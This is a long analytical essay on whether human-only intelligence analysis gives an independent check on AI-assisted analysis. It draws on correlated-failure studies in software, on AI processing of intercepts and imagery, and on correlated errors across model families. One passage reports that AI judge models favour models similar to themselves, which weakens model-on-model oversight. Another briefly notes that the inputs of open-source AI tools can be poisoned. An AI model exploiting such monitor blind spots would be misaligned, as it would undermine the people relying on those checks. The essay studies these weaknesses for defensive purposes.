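But some cases are harder than others. An army that holds the same exercise every spring is fairly easy to read, while a ruler who has told nobody his plans is hard for anyone to read. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and each group errs on 70% of those and on one in thirty of the rest. Each group still errs on 10% of all cases. But both groups err together on 49% of the hard cases, or 4.9% of all cases, and their joint errors on easy cases add another 0.1%. The joint error rate is therefore 5%, so the human-only group catches only half of the staff's errors.

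The two groups in this example never spoke to each other. They err together because an error by the staff is a sign that the case is hard, and on a hard case the human-only group will probably be wrong too. The general formula is:

joint error rate = (A's error rate × B's error rate) + covariance of A's and B's errors across cases

The covariance is the average, over all cases, of one group's chance of error times the other's on the same case, minus the product of their overall error rates. It is positive if the groups tend to find the same cases hard, and negative if the cases one group finds hard tend to be easy for the other. In the example, it is 5% minus 1%, or 4%.

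The coincident-failure ratio is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses it to ask whether an AI model that checks code misses the same flaws that another model introduces. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and the paper's example has a ratio of 5. The ratio is hard to interpret without the error rates, because they limit how high it can go. It cannot exceed 10 for two groups that each err in 1 of 10 cases, but it could reach 1,000 for two that each err in 1 of 1,000.

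Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If a question has only two possible answers, such as attack or no attack, the groups in the example agree in 90% of cases and are both wrong in 5%, so one agreement in 18 is wrong. With unrelated errors, only one agreement in 82 would be wrong.

### The 1986 experiment

Engineers have long installed spares in case parts fail. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority output. Some systems used two programs and were designed to stop if the outputs differed, by disconnecting the slat and flap controls on the Airbus A310 and by turning signals red on railways around Gothenburg. Advocates hoped that independent errors would allow cheaper testing, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

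*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether errors in separately written programs are independent. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary anti-missile system from the same specification. The program read radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another.

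Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. They checked the results against a "gold" program, which had already gone through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. The published statistics imply that there would have been about 126 tests with joint failures if the programs had failed independently, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected. This ratio counts every test on which two or more of the 27 programs failed, so it isn't directly comparable with the ratio for a single pair.

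In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same mistakes from the same teachers. Some errors were in basic geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers. Even the programmer with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, shared several faults with others.

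Avizienis and some of his former students objected that the programs had been written casually and tested too little, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, whose results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. The critics had counted identical faults, but Knight and Leveson found that quite different faults, in unrelated parts of two programs, could make both fail on the same input, just as two analysts could be wrong about the same country for different reasons.

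Majority voting still reduced failures, from about 700 of the million tests for the average program to about 40 for the average group of three.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

A theory from the same period explains this result. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models programmers' tendency to make mistakes that cause programs to fail together, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an accessible account of the model. The model covers all the programs that competent people might write from one specification, and defines an input's difficulty as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it.

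If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so teams that use the same methods should expect to fail together more often than if their failures were independent, however carefully a manager separates them. The argument is not specific to software, and Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* develops a version of it for redundant hardware.

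Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the two groups in the earlier example each found a different tenth of the cases hard, each would still err on 10% of cases, but both would err on the same case only about 0.6% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

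This is probably the best theoretical argument for an AI-free channel. People working from the reports and people working with a model might find different things hard, in which case even an average human-only group would be a valuable check. But Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and that engineers have to measure how often two programs fail together. Different methods can also err in the same direction. In 1976 Team B relied on Soviet doctrine, while the official estimators relied more on counting weapons, but both overstated the threat.

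### The 2026 repeat

AI has made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents that write and test code. They kept the original specification and the rule that a program must pass 200 tests, and they used a million new random tests. They made 69 attempts with different combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed, 12 produced no program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. The table compares their results with the students' results, with all counts out of a million tests.

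| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | AI agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority vote of three | about 40 | 131 |

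The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio does not mean the agents' mistakes were more independent, because it is pulled down by one very bad program that accounts for roughly three quarters of the expected joint failures. Among the 17 Rust programs, none of which was nearly so bad, the ratio was about 85. Voting reduced failures by a factor of about three, compared with about 18 in 1986.

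Nearly all the joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than needed to cover them if they lie almost in a line. The Rust programs failed on no other conditions and still had 419 joint failures, so this mistake seems to explain about 419 of the 429. The same failures appeared in all three languages and across different companies' models.

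The counts suggest that 18 of the 48 programs contained the circle mistake. Any trio with at least two of those programs would fail on the same tests, and nearly a third of the possible trios have at least two. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 trios. Of these, 11,844 never failed, and the others failed on at most 419 tests each.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, though "hard" fits their evidence better. They found ambiguity in only two conditions, both about angles, where a tiny rounding allowance could change the answer. The circle mistake and most of the others were plain errors. Better wording might have prevented some of these errors, but it would not have made the programs independent. Knight and Leveson went further, concluding that no shared fault in their students' programs came from the specification.

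Voting also helped in large part because the one bad program produced more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a trio usually outvoted it. Littlewood and colleagues described this benefit in 2001, comparing diversity to insurance against choosing an unusually unreliable program.

### Twelve models and the best single one

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) seems at first to contradict the repeat experiment. The researchers gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then measured how often the rest solved a problem completely.

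A single program solved a problem 88% of the time on average. A majority vote of three raised this to 90%, and a vote of five to 91%. These gains were less than half what they would have been if the programs had failed independently, and only about a quarter when all the programs in a vote came from the same model. No combination of models beat the best single model. Votes that combined GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, the most reliable pair, solved 97% of problems, and GPT-OSS alone solved 98%.

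The two studies differ mainly in what they compare voting with. Ron and colleagues compare a trio with the average program, while Nogueira and colleagues also compare their votes with the best model. Each study's data also support the other's finding. Voting beat the average program in Nogueira and colleagues' July study, and no trio in Ron and colleagues' June study could have beaten the 27 programs that never failed.

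A software company can test several models and use the best, so the July comparison is usually the right one for it. An intelligence agency doesn't know in advance which analysts will be right about the next crisis, so it is closer to someone choosing a program at random. Even extensive testing can miss a bad program. The worst program in the June study had passed all 200 of its entry tests, which a program with its failure rate would do about one time in eight.

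Nogueira and colleagues also found that changing the prompt hardly mattered and that using different models helped more. Programs written from a prompt asking for unconventional solutions failed on much the same tests as the others. An agency that tells its usual model to act as a critic may therefore get new wording without much new judgement, though results from code are limited evidence for this.

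They then read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most made the same basic mistake. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Assessments that differ in detail but share one wrong assumption could mislead a leader in a similar way.

The July study left out the largest models and included some that were already old, so its exact percentages will become outdated. Its stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than its weaker ones, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

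### From programs to intelligence analysis

Neither 2026 study ran human and AI programs on the same tests, so neither measured the covariance between human and AI failures, which matters most for an AI-free channel. Both the students and the agents made mistakes in geometry, though not always the same ones. If the 1986 programs survive, running them beside the new ones would take little effort. That experiment would still compare people with models, whereas an AI-assisted staff consists of people who use models. Such a staff shares training, professional habits and usually source material with the human-only group.

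The finding that separation alone does not make errors independent probably applies to intelligence analysts too. Some intelligence questions are hard for everyone, because the adversary is deceiving all its watchers or has not yet decided what to do. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs failed together more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones. If analysts follow the same pattern, a good record on routine questions would overstate how independent two groups' errors will be in a crisis.

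Separation is still necessary, but it makes misunderstandings harder to catch. When Boeing designed the 777, it decided against having separate teams write different versions of the software because this would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. Analysts who cannot talk to the main staff may also misunderstand the question and have nobody to correct them. Knight and Leveson handled this by answering students' questions in writing and sending the answer to everyone if a question exposed a general flaw. A human-only cell could do the same through a coordinator who has not read either group's draft.

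#### A weaker second channel

An AI-free group will probably read less in the time available and may make more errors. Suppose the AI-assisted staff err on 10% of cases and the agency can add one more team. A second AI-assisted team would also err on 10%. If the two teams were wrong together five times as often as they would be with independent errors, both would be wrong in 5% of cases. A human-only team might err on 30%. If its errors were independent of the staff's, both would be wrong in only 3% of cases, so the human-only team would be the better check despite its higher error rate. If it and the staff were wrong together twice as often as they would be with independent errors, both would be wrong in 6% of cases, and the second AI-assisted team would be the better choice.

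Even the independent human-only team would be hard to use. On questions with two possible answers, it would disagree with the staff 34% of the time, and the staff would be right in about four out of five of those disagreements. A leader could easily learn to ignore the team, as senior Israeli officers may have learned to ignore their control department. An agency could reduce this problem by asking the team to report its confidence and showing the leader only the disagreements where the team is fairly sure.

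#### No answer key

Knight and Leveson could mark every answer because they had the gold program. Intelligence agencies often learn the truth late or never. If an expected attack does not come, the adversary may have called it off, perhaps because of the warning, or may never have planned it. Many judgements are also probabilities, so an analyst who said an attack was 30% likely was not necessarily wrong if it happened.

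Agencies could score forecasts on questions with a deadline and a clear answer, such as whether a country will test a missile by the end of June, and then calculate how strongly the two groups' errors correlate. They would learn less about questions of intention, which matter more in a crisis and seldom have clear answers.

#### No majority vote

A leader with two assessments has no majority to follow. Disagreement between them can show that at least one is wrong, but not which. Two programs that disagree can trigger a safe response, such as a red signal, but a crisis often has no safe response, because waiting may let an attack succeed and mobilising may provoke one.

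For warnings, an agency could copy the protection systems of nuclear plants, in which either of two channels can order a shutdown. Leaders would take precautions if either group warned of an attack, and they would be surprised only if both missed it. They would also face more false alarms. If each group raised a false alarm on 10% of quiet occasions and these errors were independent, leaders would face one on 19% of those occasions. The figure would be lower if the groups tended to raise false alarms together. This arrangement makes sense for minor precautions, such as recalling staff from leave, but would be dangerous for a mobilisation that the other side can see.

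A third assessment would allow a majority vote, but the majority can be wrong more often than a single team. Suppose three teams each err on 10% of cases. The first and second are both wrong on one 5% of cases, the first and third on another 5%, and the second and third on another 5%. The majority would then be wrong on 15% of cases. Littlewood and colleagues mention that different methods can combine in this way. Before the Iraq war, most agencies accepted that the aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, and the two that doubted it were right. A leader does better to ask why the assessments differ than to follow the majority.

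Two groups can also be wrong in different ways. One might expect an exercise and the other a limited raid when the adversary is planning an invasion. Knight and Leveson's method counts this as a joint failure, but a leader who saw both assessments would know that the question was open. The joint-failure formula does not distinguish this case from the more dangerous one in which both groups are confident in the same wrong answer.

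#### Too few cases

Both experiments ran their programs through a million tests, while a government may face only a few serious crises in a decade. If two groups each err on 10% of cases, they should both err on one case in 100 if their errors are independent, and on five if the ratio is 5. With 100 scored questions, an agency could tell these apart roughly but not reliably. With 20, it would have a 36% chance of seeing no joint errors even if the true ratio were 5.

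Engineers have a related problem with software that hardly ever fails. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for the assumption are too weak to replace experiments. Intelligence agencies similarly see too few crises to establish by testing that an AI-free channel would be independent in one. Its independence in a crisis will therefore remain partly a matter of judgement, however many routine forecasts the agency scores.

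## Machine-processed intelligence reaching AI-free analysts

Two groups of analysts can also make the same mistakes because they read the same material. An analyst who never uses a language model still depends on other people and their software to turn radio traffic, photographs and foreign newspapers into something she can read, and AI now does a good deal of that work at American agencies.

### From a phone call to the analyst's desk

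Suppose an army officer in a neighbouring country phones his brother and says, in a regional dialect, that his unit is "going over" on Friday. In that dialect the phrase can mean crossing the border or returning to barracks across the river. An American listening station records the call along with many others.

Software may shape the report before any person has heard the call. The NSA's speaker-identification tools may pick out the officer's voice, which affects whether anyone pays attention to the recording. Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript, and machine translation turns the transcript into English. The Intercept (2015) described this sequence, drawing on documents Edward Snowden leaked. Because the translation software works from the transcript, the officer's bored tone is lost and any speech-recognition errors carry over into the English.

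A sorting model may come next. According to GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, NSA researchers had a trained person judge a sample of documents and then trained a model to find the important ones in the rest. If the model selects the officer's call, someone at the NSA writes it up, perhaps from a machine-made summary. The analyst in the AI-free cell finds the report with a search tool that ranks its results. By the time she reads the fluent sentence "We cross on Friday," models may have selected the call three times and transcribed, translated and summarised it once each.

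Much of this is older than ChatGPT. The internal NSA document *How Is Human Language Technology Progressing?* names one programme for voice analytics and another for translation and transcription, and describes plans to deploy such tools across the agency in 2012. It also mentions research on using results from existing targets to find new ones, so a mistake about the officer's call could affect whose phone the agency listened to next.

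Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that language models can also interpret slang and allusion and draw on thousands of documents at once. It is not publicly known which steps now use them. In September 2026 David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, still described AI triage as something the agency was "looking at", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

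### Photographs and newspapers

Imagery passes through fewer steps, but sometimes no person takes part in any of them. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures, computer vision marks and identifies objects in images, and the system alerts analysts to the ones that seem to matter. NGA's then director, Whitworth (2024), said that the software sometimes also writes findings and text.

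In June 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) said the agency had begun putting a border reading "machine-generated GEOINT" around products that "no human hands" had touched, and that the label mattered to readers up to the president. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* reports that the label, which software also fills in, shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the result.

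A month earlier he had said that NGA was starting to train commercial models on its own past reporting (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). Such a model may repeat the agency's old assumptions to analysts who treat its output as new evidence.

Open-source material can go through two layers of AI processing. The CIA's OSIRIS, which reached initial operation in 2023 according to *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, summarizes material that is "itself the result of AI-powered workflows", Ewbank noted in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024). Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital directorate until early 2024, stresses that OSIRIS helps specialists and does not write finished analysis. An AI-free analyst would not open OSIRIS but might well read the machine-translated articles it summarizes. The CIA's technology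 chief told SecurityWeek that other AI tools process huge amounts of foreign-language content, including video.

### How much of it a model has touched

No American agency appears to have published the share of its material that a model has translated, selected, labelled or summarised, and the closest figures measure other things.

In *National Security Space Programs*, Markham (2026), NGA's deputy director, told a House subcommittee that automated tools do "about 30 percent of basic analytic work". He was describing regional data centres that serve commands overseas, so the figure may not cover the whole agency, and he did not explain how NGA had measured it. He also said that NGA's version of Maven had more than 30,000 active users and produced millions of detections. Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says* reports that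 85 to 90 percent of the contracts under which NGA buys unclassified commercial analysis use AI. That figure would include a contract even if the contractor used AI for only one step in ten.

The true share of machine-processed material is probably high for imagery and foreign-language intercepts, because people could not review all of it without machines. NGA was taking in 70,000 new data points a second in 2023, according to The Cipher Brief. The share is probably lower for embassy cables and reports from human sources, although Ewbank writes that AI can help identify people worth recruiting.

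An agency could work out how much machine-processed intelligence reaches its own analysts. Staff could take the last 20 assessments of one country, list every report they cite, and ask the collecting agencies what software had handled each one. This might take a few people a few weeks, and an AI-free cell would learn more about its independence from the results than from any rule on chatbots.

### Altered content

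Machine-processed material can mislead the cell in three ways, and each needs a different defence. One is to change the content, as the machine did in the phone call when it chose one of two meanings. A human linguist could make the same choice but would probably notice the ambiguity and add a note. Older translation software often produced clumsy English that made readers cautious, but a modern model's mistakes are likely to be as fluent as the rest of the text.

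Image labels can mislead in the same way. If software has labeled a vehicle a fuel truck, an analyst with 200 labels to check has little reason to wonder whether it is a missile launcher.

How often this happens is largely unmeasured. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies, more than 20 of which listed invented content as a concern. Only one open-source intelligence system had a measured rate of invented content for the whole process, and that rate was 4% under favourable conditions that nobody else could reproduce.

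In the CIA journal article *Emergent Intelligence*, three current and former CIA staff, giving their own views, foresee AI that can "synthesize new data to fill gaps". An analyst would have no original source against which to check such data.

### Selection

Selection is harder to detect because an analyst's file doesn't show which reports never arrived. A model trained on a person's past choices will select more of what seemed important before, and the first sign of a new kind of attack may not resemble any of its training examples. GovCIO Media's article includes a warning that algorithms behave unpredictably on data unlike what they were trained on.

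Analysts missed relevant material before AI, when they relied on keyword searches and on overworked colleagues to decide what to pass on, and software may well miss less. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with Maven's help. But AI-free analysts who receive material through the same filter as their AI-assisted colleagues miss the same items, so a filter that improves both groups' average performance can still make a second opinion less useful.

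AI agents may move selection even earlier, to the choice of what to collect. The philosopher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, imagines a drone that sees four vehicles, a patrol that reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request for a different number of trucks. An agent built on a language model could interpret the discrepancy, send another sensor to check, and present the operator with a single picture. She writes that it is unclear how far such uses have got in practice, but that developers are already building, testing or selling agents for this kind of work. Such an agent would finish interpreting the evidence before either group of analysts began.

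### Colleagues' drafts

The third route is contact with people who use AI. CIA analysts were using generative AI on classified networks in 2024 to search, write, brainstorm and produce counter-arguments, according to Washington Technology's *The US intelligence community is embracing generative AI* (2024). Defense One reports that the agency also plans AI coworkers that would help with drafting and flag trends. A member of an AI-free cell will pick up some of this AI output without knowing it when she reads a sister agency's assessment, answers comments on her draft or attends a morning meeting.

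Even the question put to the cell can reflect an AI model's framing. Suppose a minister reads AI-drafted talking points on whether the neighbour will attack in the north, then asks the cell how soon the northern attack will come. The cell could answer without using AI and still never consider an attack in the south. It would help to have a coordinator rewrite each request in neutral terms and to let the cell answer a second question of its own choosing.

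Drafts are the easiest of the three routes to close, since it takes the cell almost no extra effort to file its own assessment before reading them. But the cell then works without its colleagues' knowledge and may waste hours on a report they have already discredited.

### Text and answers from outside the agencies

Some source material is already AI-written when an agency collects it. Russia uses AI to make fake social media content, translate and edit articles, and write headlines, according to Ewbank. An analyst who reads the Russian press in Russian, without software, may therefore still be reading AI-written text. Planted text can fool both people and machines. Researchers have documented ways to poison the inputs of open-source tools, but Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested agentic systems only under harmless conditions.

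People an agency pays for human answers may also pass on machine-generated ones. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 online workers to summarise medical abstracts, then used a text classifier and records of the workers' keystrokes to detect help from language models. They estimated that between 33 and 46 percent had used one. In a follow-up study, asking workers not to use models and making them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the estimated rate from about 30 percent. Both studies date from ChatGPT's first year, so the rates today could be quite different.

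Contractors who translate or run opinion surveys for agencies face the same temptation to use AI. A survey by Lilt, which SecurityBrief US reported in 2026, found that 49 percent of professionals responsible for translation used language models for quick work. Lilt sells AI translation, so this is weak evidence, but an agency that orders a "human" retranslation should probably find out whether the translator uses AI.

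### Curveball

People can make one bad source look like several even without software. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed on his claims but would not let American officers question him. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him in 2000 and 2001, according to Bush's commission on the Iraq intelligence failure.

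His story changed the American view of Iraq's biological weapons in late 2000 and was the main basis for that part of the October 2002 estimate. British intelligence relied on it as well. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that four sources had described the laboratories. The first was Curveball, and another was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared a fabricator nine months earlier, but nobody had connected the fabrication notice to his report.

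A reader who compared the American and British assessments in 2002 would have found that they agreed and had little reason to suspect that both depended on the same man, Curveball. This may be why no agency dissented on biological weapons, although two did on the aluminium tubes. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in 2004, and the agencies withdrew his reports. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up.

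The only American official known to have met Curveball before the war had doubts about him and said so in an e-mail the day before Powell's speech. Better analysis of the 100 reports would probably not have raised the same doubts, because they all came from his account and were fairly consistent.

A translation model, like the informant Curveball, can be a single source of error behind many reports. If it misreads the dialect phrase for "going over", it will tend to make the same mistake in every call, and ten intercepted officers will seem to confirm one another. Ten human translators would probably disagree, which would warn analysts that the translation was in doubt.

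### What a shared error does to a second opinion

Suppose the material both groups read is misleading in 4% of cases, and both get those cases wrong. Each group also makes its own mistakes in another 6% of cases, so each is wrong 10% of the time.

In the 96% of cases where the material is sound, each group errs about one time in 16, so both err together in about 0.4% of all cases. Adding the 4% of cases where the material misleads both groups gives a joint error rate of about 4.4%, against 1% if their errors were independent. The shared material accounts for all the covariance in the joint-failure formula. A third group, however careful, would only lower the rate to about 4.0%, because it would read the same misleading reports.

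A cell that goes back to the originals can do better, but only for the part of the 4% that comes from processing. If the source is lying, as Curveball was, a perfect translation will reproduce the lie.

| Arrangement | All groups wrong |
|---|---|
| Two groups with unrelated errors | 1.0% |
| Two groups, shared material misleading in 4% of cases | 4.4% |
| Three groups, same shared material | 4.0% |
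| Two groups, one correcting all processing errors, which cause three quarters of the misleading cases | 1.6% |
| The same, but processing errors cause only one quarter | 3.4% |

These figures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, and nobody has published the real ones. The last two rows show that an agency would need to know whether its past mistakes came from bad processing or bad sources before it spent money on linguists. Reviews of old failures could give a rough answer, although most of those failures predate language models.

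### Going back to the originals

Raw access means members of the cell listen to the recording and look at the photograph themselves. It is the most direct remedy for altered content, but it takes a lot of time. If a linguist needs six hours to transcribe and translate an hour of difficult audio, four linguists on 12-hour shifts can cover eight hours of recordings a day. Someone still has to choose which eight hours, and that choice will usually depend on a machine's ranking. Raw intercepts also contain the names of Americans, which agencies mask in the reports they circulate, so the cell's members would need extra training and permissions.

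It would take less work for people to retranslate a random sample. If 2% of machine translations contain an error that changes the meaning, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one. Monthly samples would give the agency an error rate for each language and show when a new model had made translations worse. They would probably miss the particular sentence that decided a crisis, so the agency should also always retranslate the few items that a key judgement depends on. Retranslating the officer's call would take someone who knows the dialect a few minutes, provided the agency still employs such a person.

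Sampling the items that machine selection discards is a poor way to find the ones that matter. If one discarded item in 10,000 matters, a person who reads 1,000 discarded items has less than a 10% chance of finding one that does. It would be better to let the cell choose a few questions and run its own plain keyword searches on them, with unranked results.

### Separate collection and better records

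Separate collection gives the most independence. In the cheapest version, the cell's staff would read the local press in the original, talk to diplomats and academics who had just been in the country, and look at commercial satellite pictures without AI. In the most expensive version, the cell would have its own agents, who take years to recruit, and each additional case officer working in the same city would increase the risk of exposure. The cell would also have to check that its informants were not selling the same story to other buyers.

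Recording which material a model has processed takes fewer resources, and US rules already provide for some of these records. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies must also keep data traceable through AI systems "to the maximum extent practicable". Federal News Network reports that new standards for open-source work cover how officers should cite AI-generated reporting.

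The directive has gaps where an AI-free cell would need it most. An agency can leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods, which could apply to many of the most sensitive reports. The directive also does not cover free public tools that an officer uses on the same terms as anyone else. It covers AI used by or for American intelligence agencies, so it would seem not to apply if a foreign service translated an interview with its own software before passing it on, as the Germans passed on Curveball's. The rules may also change, because ODNI was working on a new policy framework to speed up AI adoption in March 2026, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

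A label like NGA's shows only that a machine took part, so an analyst learns little from it if nearly every report has one. A more useful record would name the model and the step it performed, so that she could notice when seven intercepts that seem to confirm one another all went through the same translation system. The Cipher Brief's contributor wants sourcing standards to include prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. That is feasible for a translation, where the original recording can be kept beside the English. It is harder for a summary because, as Just Security's article argues, a language model's statement may not trace back to any particular source.

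If a model selects which items reach the cell, the record would have to include the ones it rejected. Logging each rejected item with its score and the model version mostly takes computing resources. It takes staff time later, when the cell asks why it never saw a report and somebody has to search the log during the crisis.

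## Several model families compared with a human-only channel

Before paying for linguists and a separate cell of analysts, an agency could compare its AI model's answers with those from other model families. A model family is the set of models that one developer builds from shared data, methods or a common base. If the agency's staff use ChatGPT, a program could put the same question to Gemini and Grok and return their answers within minutes. The Pentagon already uses several vendors, so this would need little new infrastructure. The check is useful only if the families make different mistakes, and in the code experiments they often made the same ones.

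### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

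When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks. In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and they also tended to deviate from human ratings in the same direction.

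One pair of models in the Helm data, Google's Text Unicorn and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two. An agency that bought both and compared their answers would have missed almost all of the errors they shared.

More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. Having the same developer added only about two points. On Hugging Face, a shared developer and a shared architecture each added seven or eight points. Agencies want the most accurate models, so the Helm result is more worrying for them.

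These percentages probably overstate the problem somewhat. People who erred would also agree more than a third of the time, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but Kim and colleagues did not test people on the leaderboard questions. If the answer key is wrong, two good models may both answer correctly and be counted as making the same mistake. The measure also leaves out how often both models err, which the coincident-failure ratio captures.

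In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how similar models are after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Their measure is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they always agree. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

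Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large Alibaba model marked a small model from the same family 71% correct and a Meta model 67%, although the Meta model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. If a staff asks a second model to check the first one's draft, the second could therefore approve it because the two models reason alike.

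### Why models from different companies err alike

Different developers train their models on much of the same public text. If most English-language commentary misread a foreign leader for ten years, every model that learned from it starts with the same misreading. Ghanem notes that switching vendors usually changes the tuning and perhaps the base model, but the training text stays largely the same.

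Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, could pass on mistakes more directly. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from affecting their results, but a company can also train on a rival's outputs. Outsiders usually can't tell whether this has happened.

Developers also tune their models in similar ways, by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful, and test them on the same benchmarks. Each company then has more reason to fix the errors that the benchmarks expose than to look for others. Goel and colleagues found some support for the role of tuning, since similarity rose more steeply among models tuned to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis of causes suggested that switching to a different architecture may not help much. It also suggested that harder questions were not the main cause of the trend,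 since similarity was only slightly higher on them.

None of these studies shows how much each cause contributes. If shared text matters most, buying from more vendors will help little, and an agency would do better to give the models different text.

### Newer models and questions about the future

Forecasting questions are closer than multiple-choice tests to asking whether an army will cross a border, and many of them concern geopolitics. In the preprint *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern.

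The standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of forecasters and r the average correlation of their errors. For three models and a correlation of 0.77 it gives about 1.2 (Spiro reports 1.3).

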